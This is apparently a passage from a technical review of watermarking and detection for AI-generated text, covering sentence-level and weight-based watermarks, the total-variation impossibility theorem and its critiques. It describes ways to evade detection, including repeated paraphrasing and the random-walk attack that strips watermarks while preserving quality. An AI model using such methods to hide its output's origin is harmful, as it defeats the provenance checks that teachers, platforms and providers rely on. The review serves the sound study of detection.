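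Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that "sufficiently motivated attackers" can break watermarks. They recommend watermarks for tracing text that people edit and pass on without trying to hide its origin. They are doubtful about using them in classrooms, where even a correct detection has "only minuscule benefits to the learning experience of students".

A better detector can recover some of the evidence without changing the watermark. Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026), in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, observe that paraphrasing damages some stretches of a text more than others, while a single z-score averages over the whole text. Their detector computes a z-score in each of many short windows, rewords the text further to see how stable those scores are, and passes the results to a trained classifier. After eight rounds of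 paraphrasing, it reached an AUROC of 0.912 on texts of 1,500 tokens. But again, the detection rate could be low despite that AUROC, and with a trained classifier the false positive rate can no longer be calculated from the watermark alone.

### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

A watermark could also depend on whole sentences rather than individual words. SemStamp, an early scheme of this kind, uses an embedding model to turn each sentence into a point in a space where sentences of similar meaning lie close together. The preceding sentence determines which regions of the space are green, and the language model writes candidate sentences until one falls in a green region. Replacing a few words with synonyms moves the point only slightly, so the sentence usually stays green.

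However, paraphrasers also split and merge sentences, which changes the "preceding sentence" on which the green regions depend. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that most of the results had a different number of sentences. In one of their tests, such rewriting cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22% at a 5% false-positive rate.

AliMark ties each sentence to the next eight digits of a secret binary sequence, regardless of what the previous sentence says. The detector tries joining neighbouring sentences and splitting single ones, then picks the version that best fits the secret sequence. After rewriting by DIPPER or GPT-3.5, AliMark's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.96 across two datasets and two language models. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 29% to 60% of the texts, which was still more than SemStamp's 6% to 20%.

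The green-list watermark caught less than 1% in the same tests, but Krishna and colleagues found that it still caught more than half after DIPPER's heaviest rewording. Li and colleagues may have used shorter texts or a weaker setting, and AliMark's lead over the green list could be smaller in other tests.

*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher detection rates. Its scheme applies one rule to every sentence in a response, so reordering the sentences does not damage the watermark. A secret key fixes two directions in the space of sentence meanings. Each divides the space into two sides, and the program picks one side of each at random for the whole response. The language model writes 64 candidates for each sentence. The program keeps those on the chosen sides and favours the ones far from the border, because rewording is less likely to move them across it. The detector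 infers the chosen sides from where most of the sentences lie.

Huo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite whole passages while avoiding the original's words and phrases. At a 1% false positive rate, SAMARK caught 73% to 90% of the rewritten texts, compared with 27% to 46% for the green-list watermark. These figures are for a single rewrite, and five rounds might lower them considerably.

The scheme generates about 47 tokens for every token the user sees. It also tends to make the model repeat itself, so the program has to filter out repetitive candidates. The evidence on quality is mixed. On web text from one model, an AI judge preferred SAMARK's output to unmarked text in 82% of direct comparisons, but ranked it below unmarked text on average when comparing all the methods together.

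Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* that using more secret keys hides a watermark's pattern better but makes the watermark easier to remove.

A robust watermark can also survive edits that its owner would never endorse. Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make watermarked sentences false by changing fewer than three words. About 94% of the results still had a z-score above 4. A robust watermark is therefore poor evidence that the model made the claims in a text, much as a match in a provider's store is poor evidence that the model composed an essay.

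### Watermarks in use, and watermarks in the model itself

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, works at the level of words, choosing each token through a tournament among candidates. Mansouri and colleagues cite its use on more than 20 million Gemini responses. By Huo and colleagues' measure, it needs no extra generated text. It did poorly against rewording in both of the 2026 comparisons, which tested it on open models rather than Gemini. Huo and colleagues' harder rewrite left 10% to 25% of SynthID texts detectable at 1% false positives, and in Li and colleagues' tests, DIPPER and GPT-3.5 left at most 6% detectable. SAMARK held up far better but took more than five times as long per token, which would be a serious drawback for a service used by millions.

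Sentence-level schemes don't help with open or stolen models either, because whoever runs the model can switch off sentence selection. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (*WoE Wrote It?*, 2026) address theft by training the watermark into the model's weights. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. They train three secretly chosen experts to favour a fixed green list. To check a text, the owner runs it through the watermarked model, finds where those experts were active and tests whether the tokens that follow are green unusually often.

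Across eight models, this detector caught an average of 92.5% of watermarked texts at 1% false positives. It also caught about 80% of the texts from a conventional model that te Lintelo and colleagues had trained on a watermarked model's output. But the watermark is still a preference for certain words, and a single paraphrase by another company's model lowered detection more than any other attack that left the model itself unchanged. The detection rate fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

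## Is reliable detection impossible? The proofs and the replies

Someone may still build a better detector after existing ones fail in experiments, so Sadasivan and colleagues looked for a limit on every possible detector. Their theorem depends on a single number, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text.

### A ceiling for every detector

For any collection of texts, such as all essays without a spelling mistake, there is one probability that a model's essay belongs to it and another that a person's essay does. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all possible collections. It is 0 if the model writes each text as often as people do, and 1 if some collection contains everything the model writes and nothing that people write.

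A detector with a fixed threshold also defines a collection, namely the texts it flags. Its detection rate is the probability that an AI text falls into that collection, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a human text. The gap between them cannot exceed TV, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The highest curve this inequality permits starts at TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 at a false positive rate of 1 − TV, and stays there. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, which gives the theorem:

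AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595 or catch more than 11% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV distance of at least 0.89.

Critics accept the theorem and use the same formula, but they dispute whether TV is small in practice and which two distributions a detector has to tell apart.

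### Whether better models bring the distance down

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate human text more closely and so reduce the total variation distance (TV) between the two. They call this the core of their argument but concede that it is hard to test, because there are far too many possible passages to estimate the probability of each. They offer two experiments as evidence.

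The first experiment used an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it. The researchers trained small neural networks on 20,000 three-token sequences and calculated the exact TV between the networks' output and the language itself. The TV was lower for larger networks. The second experiment compared the output of the four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, the web pages OpenAI trained them on. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group's label. The estimated TV fell with each increase in model size.

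Replacing words with five labels discards most of what makes a text recognisable. This can hide differences between human and AI writing but cannot create them, so the true TV may be much larger than the estimates and may not have fallen with them. GPT-2 was also built to continue web pages, whereas a chatbot is trained to give useful answers. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues note in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a model that helps people with moderate English skills may write better than they do, which makes its text easier to detect. However, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues observe in *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, that the stylistic markers of early AI text have largely disappeared.

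The inequality also means that TV is at least as large as any detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate, so newer detectors provide a more direct test. By this measure, TV was at least 0.93 for the essays on which Masrour and colleagues tested their detector for humanized text, and at least 0.52 for the humanized passages that Wang and colleagues gave to Jev. Even a detector that is usually wrong, as Binoculars was on passages restated by models from 2026, is evidence of a difference, because reversing its verdicts would make it usually right.

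In these tests, AI text was still distinguishable from human text in 2026, even after rewriting meant to disguise it. The figures carry sampling error, especially those from Wang and colleagues' small test. They also apply only to particular models and kinds of human writing, and another model could come closer to matching human text.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, object that people do not all write according to one "monolithic" distribution. This makes it harder for a model to match everyone's writing, but an attacker does not need it to. The theorem holds for any two distributions, and Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that attackers could train a model to imitate one person or group.

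Suppose a model's essays are within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of the essays that one group of students writes. A detector that catches 90% of the model's essays must then flag at least 85% of the group's own. If the group makes up 1% of all students, flagging 85% of its essays adds only 0.85 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, so the detector could meet the usual 1% standard while flagging most of the group.

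### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues object that the ceiling applies to one text at a time, while an investigator often has many. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot. By the definition of TV, there is some collection of posts into which a person's post falls with probability p and a bot's with probability p + TV. The investigator gathers n posts, counts how many fall into the collection, and calls the account a bot if the count exceeds (p + TV/2)n, halfway between the two expected values. If the posts are independent, the probability of a false alarm is at most

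exp(−n × TV²/2)

and the same limit applies to the probability of missing a bot. With a TV of 0.1, about 920 posts bring both below 1%. From a single post, no detector could catch more than 11% of bots at that false positive rate. Halving TV quadruples the number of posts, much as halving the excess of green tokens quadruples the length a watermark needs.

This is the worst case, where the bot does things people do all the time, only a little more often. Far fewer posts are enough if the difference lies in rare telltale passages. Suppose a tenth of the bot's posts contain something no person would write, and the rest are just like a person's. TV is again 0.1, but 44 posts give a 99% chance of finding at least one telltale passage, with no false alarms. In this case, the number of posts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV instead of 1/TV².

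The experiments support the general trend. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 with longer passages. Paraphrasing lowered it by about 15%, but it still rose with length. They also reported a less convincing result, in which a simple classifier's AUROC jumped from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, a second independent text should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. The researchers made the pairs from a limited pool of passages, so the same passage may have appeared in both training and test pairs.

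Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the sentences of one document are not independent samples, that a teacher can hardly ask a student for several essays per assignment, and that a person may edit a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues had already addressed the first point in a second theorem, which allows sentences on the same topic to depend on one another. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly each sentence depends on the earlier ones.

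However, the second theorem doesn't help much with a single essay. If all the essay's sentences belong to one topic, the proof's error limits apply only when ρ is below about half of TV. With a TV of 0.1 per sentence, ρ must be below about 0.05, however long the essay is. Sentences in a coherent argument probably depend on one another more than that. The reply therefore suits bot accounts much better than homework, as does pooling texts for a watermark test.

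The ceiling on the best possible detector limits every detector, but the guarantee for that detector doesn't extend to the ones people can build. The best detector compares how probable a text is under the model with how probable it is as human writing, and nobody knows the second probability. Chakraborty and colleagues also treat the AUROC ceiling as the score this detector always reaches, but it is certain to reach only (1 + TV)/2. Their conclusion still holds because that figure also approaches 1 as the investigator collects more independent texts.

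### What a secret key or a database changes

Krishna and colleagues argue that the impossibility proof does not apply to retrieval. The inequality holds for any detector, but the total variation distance (TV) in it changes when the detector has information beyond the text. If a model writes exactly as people do, nobody can recognise its style, and TV is 0 for a detector that sees only the text. But if the provider has stored every output, an unaltered passage from the model is certain to be in the store, while a person would almost never write the same 300 words by chance. TV is therefore close to 1 for a detector that can search the store.

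A watermark key has a similar effect, because whoever holds it can see a clear excess of green tokens in text that looks ordinary to everyone else. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) presents an extreme case, a watermark that no efficient program can detect without the key, no matter how many outputs it examines. Sadasivan and colleagues grant that TV can be high for a watermarked model, and their ceiling is then close to 1 and rules out very little.

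Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to extend this reply to ordinary models. Software chooses tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called a seed. A model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible passages, and a person is very unlikely to write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a detector cannot exploit this without the seed, and they prove that the generator raises the upper bound on any efficient detector's performance by only a negligible amount. Their answer is convincing for unmarked text but does not apply to watermarks, because a watermark detector has the secret key.

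Paraphrasing can remove this advantage. In Corollary 1, Sadasivan and colleagues apply the same ceiling to detecting paraphrases of a passage s. They now measure TV between the paraphraser's rewordings of s and passages of similar meaning that people write. If the paraphraser writes what a person would have written, a detector must either miss its output or flag the human versions too.

The corollary doesn't prove that real paraphrasers achieve this. As long as some of the watermark survives rewording, the two sets of versions still differ for anyone with the key, and how much survives has to be measured.

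The corollary is even weaker against retrieval. If a person rewords a stored answer by hand, the search flags that version too, as a teacher would want. The risk of false accusations depends on the assignment and the number of stored answers, and little on how human the paraphraser sounds.

### The proof against strong watermarks

A more serious limit for watermarks comes from Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. They prove that no such watermark exists, even with a secret key, if two premises hold:

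1. The attacker can judge whether a new text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long series of them can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker starts from the watermarked answer, makes a small change, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. This process is a random walk. Under the second premise, after enough steps the text is effectively a random choice among the good answers, independent of the starting text and therefore of the key. A detector with a low false positive rate flags few texts that are independent of its key, because otherwise it would flag honest writers too. The attacker therefore evades it with probability of nearly 1 minus the false positive rate. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half of this (45% at a false positive rate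 of 10%), because it assumes that the walk works only for answers of at least median quality.

The first premise is plausible for ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could act as the judge. They expect the premise to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The premise is less plausible where quality depends on facts that neither the attacker nor the judge can check.

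They also tested the attack on news passages of 200 tokens. The green-list watermark's average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just under the threshold for 5% false positives. GPT-4 then compared the texts and strongly preferred the original about nine percentage points more often than it did the altered version. This probably understates the loss of quality, because the measure counted mild preferences as ties and covered only passages where the attack had succeeded. Still, the attacker did not need a model as good as the watermarked one. When the small model that proposed the changes wrote passages by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text in all 40 cases.

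The second premise is more doubtful. It fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but Zhang and colleagues point out that no watermark can work there either, since a model needs several good answers to choose from. An essay on whether voting should be compulsory is a harder case. Good answers can argue either side, but someone who changes one sentence at a time can only get from one side to the other through drafts that contradict themselves, which a competent judge would reject. The attacker may therefore be unable to reach some of the good answers.

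This doesn't stop an attacker if the watermark lies in the choice of words, since each island contains plenty of unmarked wordings. A watermark in the line of argument might survive longer. Zhao and colleagues name marks in a text's outline or story ideas as a promising direction, but document-level schemes remain an open problem. The theorem also measures the attacker's work by the number of steps the walk needs before its position no longer depends on its starting point, which is hard to estimate for real text.

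This attack goes beyond paraphrasing because the final text need not keep the original meaning. A student can use any essay that would earn the same grade. Someone who wants to spread a particular false claim has less freedom, since the judge would have to reject any version that drops the claim. The attack also seems to defeat retrieval, because an essay with no remaining connection to the stored one resembles it no more than another student's essay does. However, Zhang and colleagues prove their result only for watermarks.

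The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. Zhang and colleagues consider them useful for keeping AI text out of training data and for making cheating less convenient, but not for stopping a determined attacker.

### Proofs of limited robustness

Watermark theorists have largely accepted this limit. An attacker can always substitute an unrelated text, so Zhao and colleagues define robustness relative to a "channel", meaning a particular way of altering the text. They add that even a fragile watermark can be useful, because most users will probably never try to remove it.

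Christ and Gunn prove robustness for one such class of changes. Their method uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it from a damaged copy. Ordinary codes have a visible structure, but theirs looks random to anyone without the key, provided certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. The model replaces some of the random numbers it uses to pick tokens with a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, so the text becomes a noisy copy of the codeword.

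The key contains a list of small groups of positions. In an undamaged codeword, nearly every group contains an even number of ones, while in unrelated text only about half do. Damage weakens this pattern but does not erase it. If each group has five positions and a fifth of the digits are flipped at random, about 54% of the groups will still have an even count. With enough groups, a detector can reliably distinguish 54% from 50%.

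Christ and Gunn prove that, for sufficiently long and varied text, the watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, combined with random deletions at any fixed rate below one. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker may keep changing the text until nothing of the original remains. The proof doesn't guarantee that the watermark survives paraphrasing, because a paraphraser also inserts words and reorders sentences, and its changes aren't random. At the time of their survey, Zhao and colleagues knew of no practical text watermark built on these codes.

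Zhao and colleagues recommend two tests for the same watermarked text, because a falsified text can keep its watermark. A tolerant test would find text that probably came from the model, and a strict one would confirm that the model produced a passage word for word before anyone holds the provider responsible for it. Christ and Gunn show how to build a watermark that supports both.
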